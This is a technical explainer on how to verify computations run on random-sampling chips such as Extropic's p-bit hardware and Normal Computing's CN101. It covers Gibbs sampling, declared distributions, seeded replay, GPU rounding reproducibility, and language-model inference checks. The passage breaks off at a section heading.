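# Verifying computations on chips that compute by random sampling

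## How sampling hardware works and what a correct output is

Sampling hardware consists of computer chips designed to output random draws from a programmed probability distribution. Ordinary processors use energy to suppress electrical noise so that the same input always gives the same output. Most sampling hardware instead uses the noise as a source of randomness. The field is also called probabilistic computing or thermodynamic computing, and its main commercial aim is cheaper generative AI. Programs that generate text or pictures already draw their output from a distribution, and a chip that does this physically may need far less energy than a graphics processor (GPU) that does it with arithmetic.

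To verify a computation, a verifier checks that the operator, the party who ran the machine, ran what it reports. With an ordinary chip, the verifier can run the program again and compare the results. On sampling hardware, two honest runs give different outputs, so the verifier can't tell from a mismatch whether the report is false. A better check requires a definition of a correct output, which depends on how the chip produces its outputs.

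### One p-bit

The basic circuit is the p-bit (probabilistic bit), which outputs 0 or 1 at random. Its input sets the probability of each. In p-bits made by the American company Extropic, the output voltage jumps between a high and a low level, and a control voltage sets the fraction of time it spends high, according to the company's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025). The formulas are simpler with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, and physicists call a variable with these two values a spin.

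A p-bit becomes useful once its input depends on other p-bits. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, give the rule for Extropic's Z1 chip. P-bit i takes the value +1 with probability

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(2hᵢ + 2 Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here hᵢ is the p-bit's own bias, the sum runs over its neighbours, sⱼ is the current value of neighbour j, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly neighbour j influences the p-bit. A positive coupling makes the two p-bits more likely to take the same value.

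For example, a p-bit might have bias 0.1 and three neighbours with values +1, +1 and −1, each with coupling 0.5. The weighted sum of the neighbours is 0.5, so the argument of σ is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, and the p-bit comes out +1 with probability 0.77. If one of the two positive neighbours flips, the argument becomes −0.8 and the probability drops to 0.31. For any finite biases and couplings, σ stays strictly between 0 and 1, so either value can always come up.

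Two readings of a physical p-bit taken close together tend to agree, because the voltage has not had time to jump. *A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming* (Verdon, Tyrpak and colleagues, 2026) models the correlation between readings a time τ apart on Extropic's test chip as e^(−τ/τ₀), with a relaxation time τ₀ of about 100 nanoseconds. The correlation is still 0.37 after 100 nanoseconds and takes about 460 nanoseconds to fall below one per cent. Bits sampled faster than that have the right average but are not independent.

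### Four p-bits and one sweep

Connected p-bits form what physicists know as an Ising model, originally a model of magnets. Each joint setting of all the spins, a state, has an energy:

E(s) = −Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the second sum counts each connected pair once. The Boltzmann distribution then gives state s the probability e^(−E(s))/Z. Low-energy states are likely and high-energy states are rare. The number Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible state, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. A network of this kind with adjustable biases and couplings is called a Boltzmann machine.

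Suppose four p-bits A, B, C and D are joined in a ring, in that order, with no biases and every coupling equal to 0.5. The ring has 16 states. The two in which all four p-bits agree have energy −2, the two in which the values alternate around the ring have energy +2, and the other twelve have energy 0. So Z = 2e² + 12 + 2e⁻² ≈ 27.05. Each all-equal state has probability 0.273, each alternating state 0.005, and each of the others 0.037.

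Z is easy to compute when it has only sixteen terms. For a chip with 269,568 p-bits, the number of states has more than 81,000 digits, so computing the sum is infeasible for a general choice of couplings. The ratio of two states' probabilities is still easy to compute, because Z cancels and leaves e raised to the difference in energy.

That cancellation makes it possible to sample without knowing Z. If every spin except sᵢ is held fixed, the energy with sᵢ = −1 exceeds the energy with sᵢ = +1 by 2hᵢ + 2ΣJᵢⱼsⱼ, so the odds in favour of +1 are e to that power, which is the p-bit rule again. A p-bit that follows the rule therefore redraws its spin from the correct conditional distribution given its neighbours. Drawing from a joint distribution by repeatedly redrawing each variable in this way is called Gibbs sampling. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes the company's chips as Gibbs sampling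 built directly in circuitry, with one hardware cell for each variable.

The ring can update two p-bits at once. A and C are not joined to each other, and neither are B and D, so one can colour A and C black and B and D white, as on a checkerboard. Start with A = C = +1 and B = D = −1, the unlikely alternating state, and run one sweep:

1. Redraw the black p-bits. Both neighbours of A are −1, so the argument of σ is −2 and A becomes +1 with probability 0.119. The same holds for C. Suppose A comes out −1 and C, against the odds, +1.
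2. Redraw the white p-bits. B now has one neighbour at −1 and one at +1, which cancel, so its probability is exactly one half, and so is D's. Suppose B comes out −1 and D +1.

The state's energy has gone from +2 to 0. These two block updates make up one sweep, or Gibbs iteration. A sampling run consists of many sweeps followed by a readout.

If the process runs long enough, the chance of finding the ring in any given state approaches that state's Boltzmann probability, whatever state it started in. This approach is called mixing, and its speed depends on the couplings. With couplings of 0.5, the ring is close to its long-run distribution within ten sweeps. With couplings of 2, it needs thousands, because the all-up and all-down states become two deep energy valleys and the ring has to pass through unlikely states to get from one to the other. Extropic describes the same problem in models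 of real data, where one valley might hold pictures of dogs and another pictures of aeroplanes, and says that the time to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with its height.

### The machines in December 2026

Extropic's first silicon, X0, is a test chip. It has p-bits, as well as circuits that choose among more than two values and circuits that produce Gaussian noise, all physically separate from one another. Users access it through XTR-0, a desktop system with an ordinary processor and an FPGA, a digital chip whose logic can be reconfigured. Verdon and colleagues explain that the FPGA carries samples and control signals between the circuits, so software decides which variable influences which. This allows any pattern of connections, but every operation requires a round trip through the FPGA. By the summer of 2026, the company had built dozens of XTR-0 systems and shipped them to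 early users, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026).

Z1 is the chip meant for real workloads. It is taped out, meaning Extropic has sent the finished design for manufacture, and the company plans early access for 2027. The chip has 269,568 p-bits in eight cores, measures less than twelve millimetres on a side and uses under one watt. The p-bits sit on a grid, and each has connections, fixed in the silicon, to 16 others nearby, at offsets such as one square along, or two along and one up. Every permitted offset covers an odd number of squares, so if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every connection joins a black square to a white one. Two block updates therefore suffice for the whole chip, as they did for the ring. The host can also clamp chosen p-bits, which holds them at fixed values while the rest keep sampling. This gives samples from the conditional distribution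 of the free p-bits.

Most of what is known about Z1's behaviour comes from models of it. Amico and colleagues ran all their demonstration programs in software. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Part of the money would pay for bringing the first Z1 clusters online and for Z1.5, a version made at an American foundry.

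A verifier would rely on the Z1's number of coupling parameters, but the published figures disagree. *From One to One Billion* lists 215,904, which cannot be right for the graph described. With 269,568 p-bits, 16 neighbours each and two p-bits to an edge, the graph would have 2,156,544 edges. The text of Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a September post on running transformer-like models on the chip, gives 2,135,904, about one per cent lower. P-bits at the borders of the grid lack some neighbours, which would explain a gap of that size. The smaller figure, which also appears in a caption in *Z1T*, is almost certainly a typing error, because it is 2,135,904 with the 3 missing.

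The other figure is the sampling rate, which Extropic advertises as more than 50 MHz. Amico and colleagues promise between one and ten million Gibbs iterations per second in their main text. An appendix to their paper largely explains the gap. A newer p-bit design loses its correlation with its previous value faster, and the maximum update clock has risen to 50 MHz. The relaxation times are consistent with this explanation. At 50 MHz the ticks are 20 nanoseconds apart, and a p-bit with a relaxation time of 100 nanoseconds would still have a correlation of 0.82 with its previous value. Bringing the correlation below one per cent takes 460 nanoseconds, and waiting that long twice per sweep gives about a million sweeps per second, the bottom of the older range. To run properly at 50 MHz, a p-bit would need a relaxation time of about 4 nanoseconds, and Verdon and colleagues report designs on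 the X0 process with relaxation times as short as one nanosecond. It is unclear whether one clock tick updates one colour or both, so the top speed is either 25 or 50 million sweeps per second.

Neither number is a rate of independent samples. Amico and colleagues' energy estimates assume 250 sweeps before each readout. At 50 million sweeps per second, such a workload yields at most 200,000 independent samples per second. By the same estimates, updating a p-bit once uses about 7 femtojoules, and sending its value off the chip uses about 1,700, roughly 240 times as much. An operator who kept every intermediate state of a run for later checking would lose most of the energy saving.

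Normal Computing, Extropic's closest competitor, built its first machine to work with continuous quantities instead of bits. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) calls the machine a stochastic processing unit. It has eight cells on a printed circuit board, each built from a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor, and the state of each cell is a fluctuating electrical signal. In the simplest model of such dynamics, a quantity x drifts back towards zero at a rate γ while noise of strength D perturbs it. After long enough, x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance D/γ. When several cells are coupled, their long-run distribution is a Gaussian in several dimensions, and its covariances can encode the inverse of a matrix that the user has programmed in. Normal Computing reported its first matrix inversion of this kind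 in November 2023.

The company's later chip, CN101, is digital. Coles (2026), in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, describes it as the first thermodynamic computer in digital CMOS, the standard technology for computer chips, and dates its tape-out to July 2025. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, dates the first test to August 2025. A digital chip cannot hold a continuous value, so CN101 approximates the noisy dynamics with a random walk on a grid of values. According to Coles, this method converges as well as the textbook one. CN101 has generated small images, both on a single chip and on six working together.

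Normal Computing had scheduled a successor, CN201, for 2026. The announcements on its website up to 3 December include no such chip. The newest hardware there is Monad, a language-model accelerator designed by AI agents and running on an FPGA. The company now says its focus is language models.

University groups are building samplers as well. In October, Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026, *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*) put continuous-valued units on an FPGA and used them to perform Gibbs updates. A digital pseudorandom generator supplies the randomness, and the group leaves physical noise for future work. They warn that finite precision, correlations between the random numbers and errors in a lookup table can all shift the distribution the machine actually samples from.

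### Only a distribution can be wrong

No single output from free p-bits can be wrong, because every state has positive probability. Only the distribution the outputs come from can be right or wrong. For example, a correctly working four-p-bit ring returns the alternating state with probability 0.005, or about once in 200 draws. Even after a single sweep, the ring can be in any state, because both blocks have been redrawn and each p-bit could have come out either way. The one exception is for clamped p-bits. If the operator says that a p-bit was clamped at +1 and the output shows −1, the output is wrong.

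The verifier therefore compares the declared distribution, which the operator says the samples come from, with the distribution the hardware actually produces. The two will never agree exactly, so the verifier needs a measure of how far apart they are. Two measures appear throughout this literature.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a p-bit is declared to output 1 with probability 0.7 but actually does so with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. Whatever a user does with one sample, this error changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1.

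KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the same outcome, with the average taken under one of the distributions. With the declared distribution P doing the averaging and the real one Q in the denominator, the p-bit gives

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.0226. The divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, but it is not symmetric, and the order can matter a great deal. If a p-bit's declared probability of a 1 is 0.01 but the real device is stuck at 0, the total variation distance is only 0.01. The KL divergence with P in front is infinite, because the real device never produces an output that the declaration allows. With Q in front, it is 0.01. Users who care about rare events will want the divergence with P in front, but others will find it far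 too strict.

The KL divergences of independent parts add, which makes the measure convenient for large chips and long programs. Amico and colleagues use this property for programs that chain many sampling steps together. The divergence of the whole recorded sequence is the sum of the steps' average divergences, and discarding part of the record before reading the answer cannot increase it.

On a big chip, small errors in individual p-bits can produce a large total variation distance between the declared and actual joint distributions. Suppose 269,568 independent p-bits are declared to be fair coins but in fact come up 1 with probability 0.51. Each p-bit is off by only 0.01, but the distance between the two joint distributions is above 0.99999. A chip that matched the declaration would produce about 134,784 ones per readout, with a standard deviation of about 260. This chip produces about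 137,480, which is more than ten standard deviations higher. One readout is therefore overwhelming evidence against the declaration, although the declared distribution could still have produced it. A chip whose p-bits are each accurate to one per cent may thus sample from a distribution far from the declared one. Measurements are needed to determine how accurate real p-bits are and therefore what deviation a test should accept.

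Some users look only at averages of many samples. Extropic's *Z1T* proposes averaging a p-bit's output over many draws to get the activation of a unit in a neural network, which is an ordinary number. The average approaches a correct value as the number of draws grows, but any finite average misses that value by a random amount, about the standard deviation of one draw divided by the square root of the number of draws. Each extra bit of precision requires four times as many samples, and a p-bit with a standard deviation of 1 needs 65,536 independent draws for 8 bits. Even then, two correctly computed averages will differ in their last digits.

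### What the operator has to declare

It is tempting to take the Boltzmann distribution as the standard and leave it there. But a chip reaches that distribution only in the limit of infinitely many sweeps, and every real run stops after some number K. The state at that point follows a distribution of its own, which depends on K and on where the run began. For the four-p-bit ring, started with B and D at −1, it is possible to work out exactly how far this distribution lies from the Boltzmann distribution:

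| Sweeps K | Distance, couplings of 0.5 | Distance, couplings of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.494 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.438 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
| 3,000 | below 0.001 | 0.009 |

Every p-bit in both columns follows its rule perfectly. Even so, an operator who runs ten sweeps of the strongly coupled ring and declares that the samples come from the Boltzmann distribution is wrong, because the distribution after ten sweeps is at a distance of 0.494 from it. The declaration would be true for the same samples if the operator had instead declared "ten sweeps from this starting state."

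The two kinds of declaration suit different checks. The long-run distribution has a formula, at least up to Z, so a verifier can compute the relative probability of any two outputs. The K-sweep distribution usually has no usable formula on a large chip, but a verifier with enough ordinary computing power can simulate the process that produces it. Coles explains that Normal Computing builds devices that stay away from equilibrium so that they finish on a set schedule without waiting to settle. For these devices, only the distribution at the stated time matters. In the single-cell model, a cell started at x₀ and read after a time t has mean x₀e^(−γt) and variance (D/γ)(1 − e^(−2γt)), which approach the long-run values of 0 and D/γ only for large t.

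The declaration should also include the update rule, because a rule can look right locally and still produce the wrong distribution. Verdon and colleagues simulated an Ising ring of eight spins. With correct two-colour Gibbs updates, 6,000 runs of 240 sweeps came within a total variation distance of 0.052 of the Boltzmann distribution. Part of that distance must be sampling noise, since 6,000 draws over 256 states never match their probabilities exactly. When they instead updated the ring one edge at a time, applying a valid two-spin update to each edge, the distance was 0.402. More sweeps would not have fixed this, because a correct update applies the function σ to the sum of the neighbours' pulls on a spin, and adding up separate responses to each neighbour gives a different long-run distribution.

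Z1 stores two coupling values for each edge, one for each direction. If they differ, the energy function no longer describes the chip. Amico and colleagues note that a long-run distribution still exists but generally has no closed-form expression. An operator who wants to declare a Boltzmann distribution must therefore declare equal couplings in both directions. The operator must also state the sign convention, because the general energy formula in *Z1T* has no minus signs, while a later formula in the same post and the one in Amico and colleagues have them. Reading parameters under the wrong convention turns the most likely states into the least likely ones.

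A customer typically starts from a program that the chip cannot run directly, and software translates it into biases and couplings that approximate it. Amico and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the limits of the chip's graph and coupling range, to training that stops early, and to training samples drawn before the process had mixed. A chip could therefore sample perfectly from the translated model and still not match the distribution the customer wanted. For a test of the hardware, the declaration has to refer to the parameters actually loaded, but no test of the chip can show whether those parameters serve the customer well.

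A usable declaration must therefore specify the biases, the couplings in both directions, the energy convention and temperature, any clamped values, the starting state, the update order, the number of sweeps, and which p-bits the operator reads out. It must also specify how the samples depend on one another. Once the strongly coupled ring has mixed, each readout on its own follows the declared distribution, but two readouts taken one sweep apart will almost always be identical. A thousand consecutive readouts carry little more information than one, so a test that treats them as independent will reject an honest operator.

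## Checking by running the computation again, and what physical noise takes away

Customers who rent a model from a hosting company want to know that they get the model they pay for. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kimi K2, a language model that many companies host. At some of them, coarse statistics on the model's use of software tools were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. Governments would also need to verify AI computation under any treaty that limits AI development, because each side would want evidence that the other was complying.

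*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into checking that an operator produced its models and outputs as declared, that the declarations cover everything the known data centres did, and that no hidden data centres exist. The search for hidden sites is much the same whatever chips they contain. For a known machine, inspectors must still determine whether the operator used the declared model and data, whether it did the declared amount of work, and whether it ran anything else.

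### Commit, pick, rerun, compare

Re-execution means running part of the computation again and comparing the results. On an ordinary chip it can answer the first two questions and sometimes helps with the third. It has four steps:

1. The operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the intermediate state, along with the inputs and settings. It then publishes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
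2. The verifier picks some segments between checkpoints at random. It does so only after the operator has published the hashes, so that the operator can't tidy up just the segments it knows the verifier will look at.
3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, confirms its hash and runs the segment again.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

Jia and colleagues brought the method to machine learning in 2021 with proof-of-learning, a proposed way for a developer to show that it trained a model. The developer keeps checkpoints and the order of the training data, and the verifier repeats selected training steps. Because two GPUs rarely agree to the last digit, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied the idea to arms control. In Shavit's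 proposal, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in memory, and inspectors check that the snapshots fit the training runs the operator has declared. An operator might design code or data specifically to pass a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues still list as an open research problem.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version for language models. The customer's signed request fixes the software package, the GPU type, the driver version and the seed. The seed is a short number from which a pseudorandom generator reproduces the same sequence of random-looking bits. The operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output, with a signed receipt containing their hashes. Anyone can then dispute the result for a limited time. In a formal dispute, a committee of verifiers reruns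 the request, and each member votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds say it does, the operator loses money it deposited in advance.

A verifier needs to rerun only a small sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which hardly depends on the total number of records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Checking 3,200 records catches this operator with probability 0.96. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, rerunning 3,200 exchanges of average length takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the daily computation behind OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access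 to models. But sampling only helps against cheating on a steady share of the work, since a sample of this size has about a three-in-a-million chance of including a single false record among a billion.

### Rounding differences

The comparison in the last step is simple only if an honest rerun gives the same result. Even on ordinary GPUs it often doesn't, because computers round after each addition and the rounding depends on the order. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the 16-bit numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Added from left to right, they give 1. If the last two are added first, their sum is −65,503, which the format cannot represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0. Different GPU generations add in different orders, so the same short product comes out as 0 on an Nvidia L40S and as 0.0020 on an A100.

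*Hawkeye* removes this difference for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Badash and colleagues worked out how each type of GPU adds by testing it with specially chosen numbers. To learn which products a chip adds together first, they make one group of products large, but cancelling to exactly zero, and keep all the other terms tiny. They then run the sum again with the group replaced by zeros. If the chip finishes adding the group before adding anything else, the two results are identical. If it adds the tiny terms earlier, rounding loses some of them and the results differ. Further tests reveal the direction of rounding and the precision of the intermediate sums. Using these rules, an ordinary processor reproduced 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplications bit for bit in every test, across three GPU generations and three number formats. The verifier only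 needs to know which GPU the operator used.

Cankaya extended exact replay to a whole language model. With standard software and no special settings, repeated runs gave identical results as long as certain conditions stayed fixed. An operator therefore has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the model was split across GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together at each step). Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of the GPU. For one of the model's attention blocks, run on 4,000 tokens, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values.

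The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on the state of the memory and the chip's temperature, so it can't be determined from the recorded settings. In Cankaya's tests, only some models with weights compressed to integers had this problem, and switching to different GPU code removed it for one of them. Training is harder to replay exactly because several standard routines for computing gradients use atomic additions. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them, but the exact replay covers only inference, the use of a finished model.

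Rounding can also help a verifier check whether the operator ran anything else. If an operator adds a hidden request to a batch, the larger batch often changes the order of additions for the declared requests, which changes the last digits of their results. The contents of the other requests never affected the results, so the verifier can learn at most that the batch was larger than declared. Batch size also stopped making a difference when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so the method would miss a hidden request in that case.

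### Draws from a known seed

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and then draws one at random. On an ordinary computer the randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, so a verifier with the seed can repeat the draw.

Token-DiFR, a check by Karvonen and colleagues, is built around a common way of drawing tokens, in which the software adds a random number generated from the seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.50, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.30 and 0.95. The totals are 2.30 and 2.45, so the second token wins. A verifier whose GPU rounds a little differently might get 2.31 and 2.44, which still picks the second token. If the operator reports the first token instead, its total on the verifier's GPU is 0.13 below the winner's, far more than rounding explains. If the totals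 had been 2.300 and 2.301, rounding alone could explain a mismatch. Token-DiFR therefore averages the shortfall over many tokens and raises an alarm when the average exceeds what honest machines produce.

The verifier feeds the operator's reported text back into the model instead of generating its own, so one harmless early mismatch doesn't make the two runs diverge. This also saves time, because a GPU can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. With a shared seed, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When an operator had compressed the weights to 4 bits to save money, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish its output from honest output almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

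Karvonen and colleagues also tested a check that works without the seed. It measures cross-entropy, which is high when the declared model assigns low probability to the reported tokens. For some faults, including compressed weights, it needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR. An operator running a compressed model could also easily evade it by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are, until the average cross-entropy matched that of the honest model. The check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still caught the fault. A shared seed therefore reduces the number of samples needed and leaves a dishonest operator almost no room to choose its output.

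### Physical noise leaves no seed

A software p-bit that should output 1 with probability 0.77 draws a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is below 0.77. The seed determines every u in the run. Verdon and colleagues explain that the randomness in Extropic's X0 comes from thermal noise, caused by the heat-driven motion of electrons, and from shot noise, which arises because current consists of separate charges. The hardware p-bit outputs only a 0 or a 1, so a verifier who sees a 1 doesn't know what the noise was, and could not recreate it anyway.

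Without the original run's noise, a rerun only draws a new sample. Two honest runs of the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 0.5 end in the same state about one time in six. For 269,568 independent fair p-bits, as many as the Z1 has, the chance of a match is 2 to the power −269,568. In a coupled network, one changed bit also alters the probabilities of its neighbours, so two runs that start in the same state soon diverge.

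In principle, an operator could record the noise, but it would have to digitise the fluctuating voltage at every p-bit faster than the p-bit switches. The verifier would also need a model of each transistor accurate enough to turn that voltage into the right output, and even a small error would flip some bits. Recording the outputs is far easier, since a p-bit's output is only one bit.

An exact rerun depends on whether the verifier can reproduce the noise, not on how much noise there is. A pseudorandom generator's output can look just as random as a physical source's, but a verifier with the seed can replay it exactly. Atomic additions on a GPU introduce only tiny changes, but the seed isn't enough to replay them exactly because their order depends on chance physical variations. These changes are usually small enough for the verifier to allow for with a tolerance. That doesn't work for a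 p-bit, because noise determines the whole bit and a tolerance on individual outputs would have to accept any output.

### Replacing the noise with a verifier's seed

One remedy is a test mode in which a pseudorandom generator replaces the noise. This already works in chips that compute with streams of random bits. *GEO*, a neural-network accelerator design, generates its streams with linear-feedback shift registers. Such a register is a row of n bits that shifts one place at each clock tick and fills the empty place with a combination of its own bits. With the best choice of bits to combine, it runs through 2ⁿ − 1 patterns before repeating. The starting pattern serves as the seed, and with the same seed, the same inputs always give the same outputs.

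Extropic's software can already make the swap. Torx, the company's programming framework, describes a program as a sequence of small random operations and leaves the source of the random bits as a separate choice. Verdon and colleagues ran the same program with software randomness and with bits from an X0 p-bit, and changed only the source. Extropic offers this as a convenience for programmers, but a verifier could use it as a check:

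1. The operator commits to the program and its parameters.
2. The verifier chooses a seed.
3. The operator runs the program with random numbers generated from that seed.
4. The verifier runs the same program with the same seed on its own computer and compares every bit.

A match is good evidence that the program, the parameters and the digital control logic are as declared. But the test bypasses the noise circuits, so a chip whose p-bits have the wrong probabilities would still pass. The evidence also covers only the time of the test. An operator could load different parameters an hour later, and there would be no seed for checking the ordinary output. Whether a distrusted operator can be made to use an agreed seed for real work is a separate problem.

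How much the test covers depends on the chip. On the XTR-0, every sample already passes through the FPGA, which could substitute seeded bits while the rest of the system runs as usual. On the Z1, each p-bit combines its neighbours' signals and adds noise in the same circuit. To run the Z1 from a seed, Extropic would have to build a second, digital source of randomness into the chip. Otherwise, the seeded run would have to happen in a simulator, which tests none of the Z1's hardware. The verifier would also have to test the translated program that the Z1 runs, because a seeded run of the original could pass even if the translation was wrong.

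An operator could make all of its work replayable by running everything from a seed. But it would then have to generate pseudorandom numbers, which is one of the overheads that Coles says thermodynamic hardware exists to avoid.

### Whether anyone can replay CN101

Normal Computing's CN101 is digital, so its randomness could be pseudorandom, in which case a seed might be enough to replay a computation. It is unclear from the company's descriptions whether this is so. Coles calls the chip a "stochastic digital computer" but also argues that hardware of this kind should use its own physical noise instead of generating randomness in software. ARIA quotes Marc Bright, who leads Normal Computing's silicon team, saying the approach works with "a modelling of the noise" in chips, which could mean either a digital imitation of noise or a circuit that uses physical noise.

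The chip's random walk on a grid would work with either. Duffield, Aifer and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations*, give the rule for each step. In a time δt, a quantity x moves up or down by a fixed distance δx or stays put. If x has drift f and noise strength σ, the probabilities of moving up and down are

p₊ = (δt/2δx)(σ²/δx + f) and p₋ = (δt/2δx)(σ²/δx − f).

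These give an average movement of f·δt and an average squared movement of σ²·δt, as the continuous process requires. With f = −1, σ = 1, δt = 0.01 and δx = 0.1, x moves up with probability 0.45 and down with probability 0.55, and never stays put. Each step is then a single biased coin flip, which a shift register can supply just as well as a noisy transistor.

Even with a known seed, differences in timing could make two runs diverge, as they do with atomic additions, but with larger consequences. Coles reports that the chip's tiles run asynchronously, each on its own local clock. Suppose that the drift in one tile depends on a value in another. If the first tile's clock runs slightly faster than usual, the tile may read the other's value before an update instead of after it, and its probability of moving up might be 0.455 instead of 0.45. A random number of 0.452 then moves x up instead of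 down, so the two runs diverge even though they used the same random numbers.

Independent clocks don't have to cause this. If each tile waits for a particular update from its neighbour before it takes a step, clock speed affects only when the result arrives. Alternatively, the chip could record the order in which updates arrive so that the verifier can replay it. Coles lists lockstep synchronisation as another overhead that random computations can avoid, which suggests that the tiles don't always wait. He also says that the chip works on all the layers of a network at once and that averaging the outputs of several chips improves their quality. So the chips evidently don't all produce the same errors, but different seeds or physical noise would explain that equally well. On the public evidence, a verifier cannot count on replaying a CN101 run. To change that, Normal Computing would have to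 disclose where the random bits come from, how to set the seed if there is one, and whether timing can affect the result.

### Replaying everything after the samples

The other remedy does not change the noise. The operator records the samples the chip produces, and the verifier repeats everything that ordinary computers did with them. This works on any sampling hardware, including chips without a test mode.

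In an experiment on X0, Verdon and colleagues wanted samples from an Ising ring of eight spins, but used a p-bit only to draw each spin independently, which gives a simpler distribution q. Ordinary software then corrected for the difference by importance sampling. It weighted each sample x by π(x)/q(x), where π(x) is the probability of x in the real ring, and computed weighted averages. The 20,000 samples have eight bits each, so a complete log takes up only 20 kilobytes. A verifier can use it to recompute every weight and the final result, up to rounding error.

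The replay assumes that the samples came from q. If the p-bit should output 1 with probability 0.7 but does so with probability 0.6, the weights are still calculated for 0.7, so the final averages are wrong and the verifier reproduces them exactly. An operator could also make up the samples on a laptop, or draw a thousand sets and submit the one that gives the answer it wants. Karvonen and colleagues point out the same gap in checks that compare a language model's internal values. An operator can write any text, run the model over it and submit correct internal values, because those values show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. Closing the gap for sampling hardware requires statistical tests of the samples.

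The log's contents should depend on what the verifier wants to test later. Logging only the final readouts takes little extra energy, because those bits have to leave the chip anyway, but the log still gets large. At the top advertised speed, with 250 sweeps per readout, a Z1 would produce about 6.7 gigabytes of readouts per second, or 580 terabytes a day. The verifier would have to choose its segments soon after the operator commits to them, so that the operator can delete the rest. Recording the state after every sweep would let the verifier compute the probability behind each update and compare it with the outcome. By Amico and colleagues' estimates, this would use about 120 times as much energy as reading out only the final state. For a CN101-style random walk, a full record takes one or two bits per variable per step.

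A verifier also can't learn much from a log of final readouts about how much work the chip did. On a GPU, a verifier who reruns a segment knows how many operations it takes. On sampling hardware, extra sweeps have almost no effect on the samples once the process has mixed. An operator who declared 1,000 sweeps of the weakly coupled four-p-bit ring could stop after 100 and still produce practically the same samples. The verifier also couldn't use the log to detect a second program running on p-bits that the first one doesn't use. If the two groups of p-bits aren't connected, the second program doesn't affect the first one's samples, whereas a hidden request on a GPU can be detected because it can change the last digits of the results. To detect either missing sweeps or a second program, the verifier would need evidence other than the samples, such as the power measurements that Baker and colleagues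 propose for data centres.

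## Computations whose answer can be checked directly

Users of sampling hardware often draw samples only to find a single answer. The verifier can then check that answer directly, without knowing how the operator found it or testing any distribution.

### The energy of a returned state

Many scheduling and design problems translate into an Ising model whose lowest-energy state is the best solution. The chip samples low-energy states often, so the operator runs it for a while and reports the best state it found. The verifier then calculates that state's energy. For a program that fills the Z1, this means adding about 270,000 bias terms and 2.1 million coupling terms, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The chip's noise and calibration don't matter here, because a good state is a good solution even if a badly calibrated chip found it.

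A low energy doesn't prove that no lower one exists. In the four-p-bit ring with couplings of 0.5, each coupling contributes at best −0.5, so the energy can't go below −2. The all-equal states reach that bound, which proves they are optimal. If one coupling changes sign, no state can satisfy all four, and the lowest energy is −1. The bound is still −2, so a verifier who receives a state with energy −1 can't tell from the bound whether a better one exists. With 16 states the verifier can try them all, but a full-size chip has far too many states for that.

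Sometimes a better bound is available. Verdon and colleagues trained a simulated sampling program on the max-cut problem, which is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Their network had eight nodes and 12 links, and in most runs the program found a division that cut all 12, the most possible. For larger networks, they cite the Goemans–Williamson method, an ordinary algorithm that guarantees a cut at least 0.878 times as large as the best possible. It also produces an upper limit on the best cut. If the limit is 1,000 links and the operator's answer cuts 950, the answer is within five per cent of the best, regardless of who found it or how.

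A treaty inspector learns much less from this check, because the state's low energy gives no evidence of which machine found it or how long that machine ran.

### Solving equations with noise

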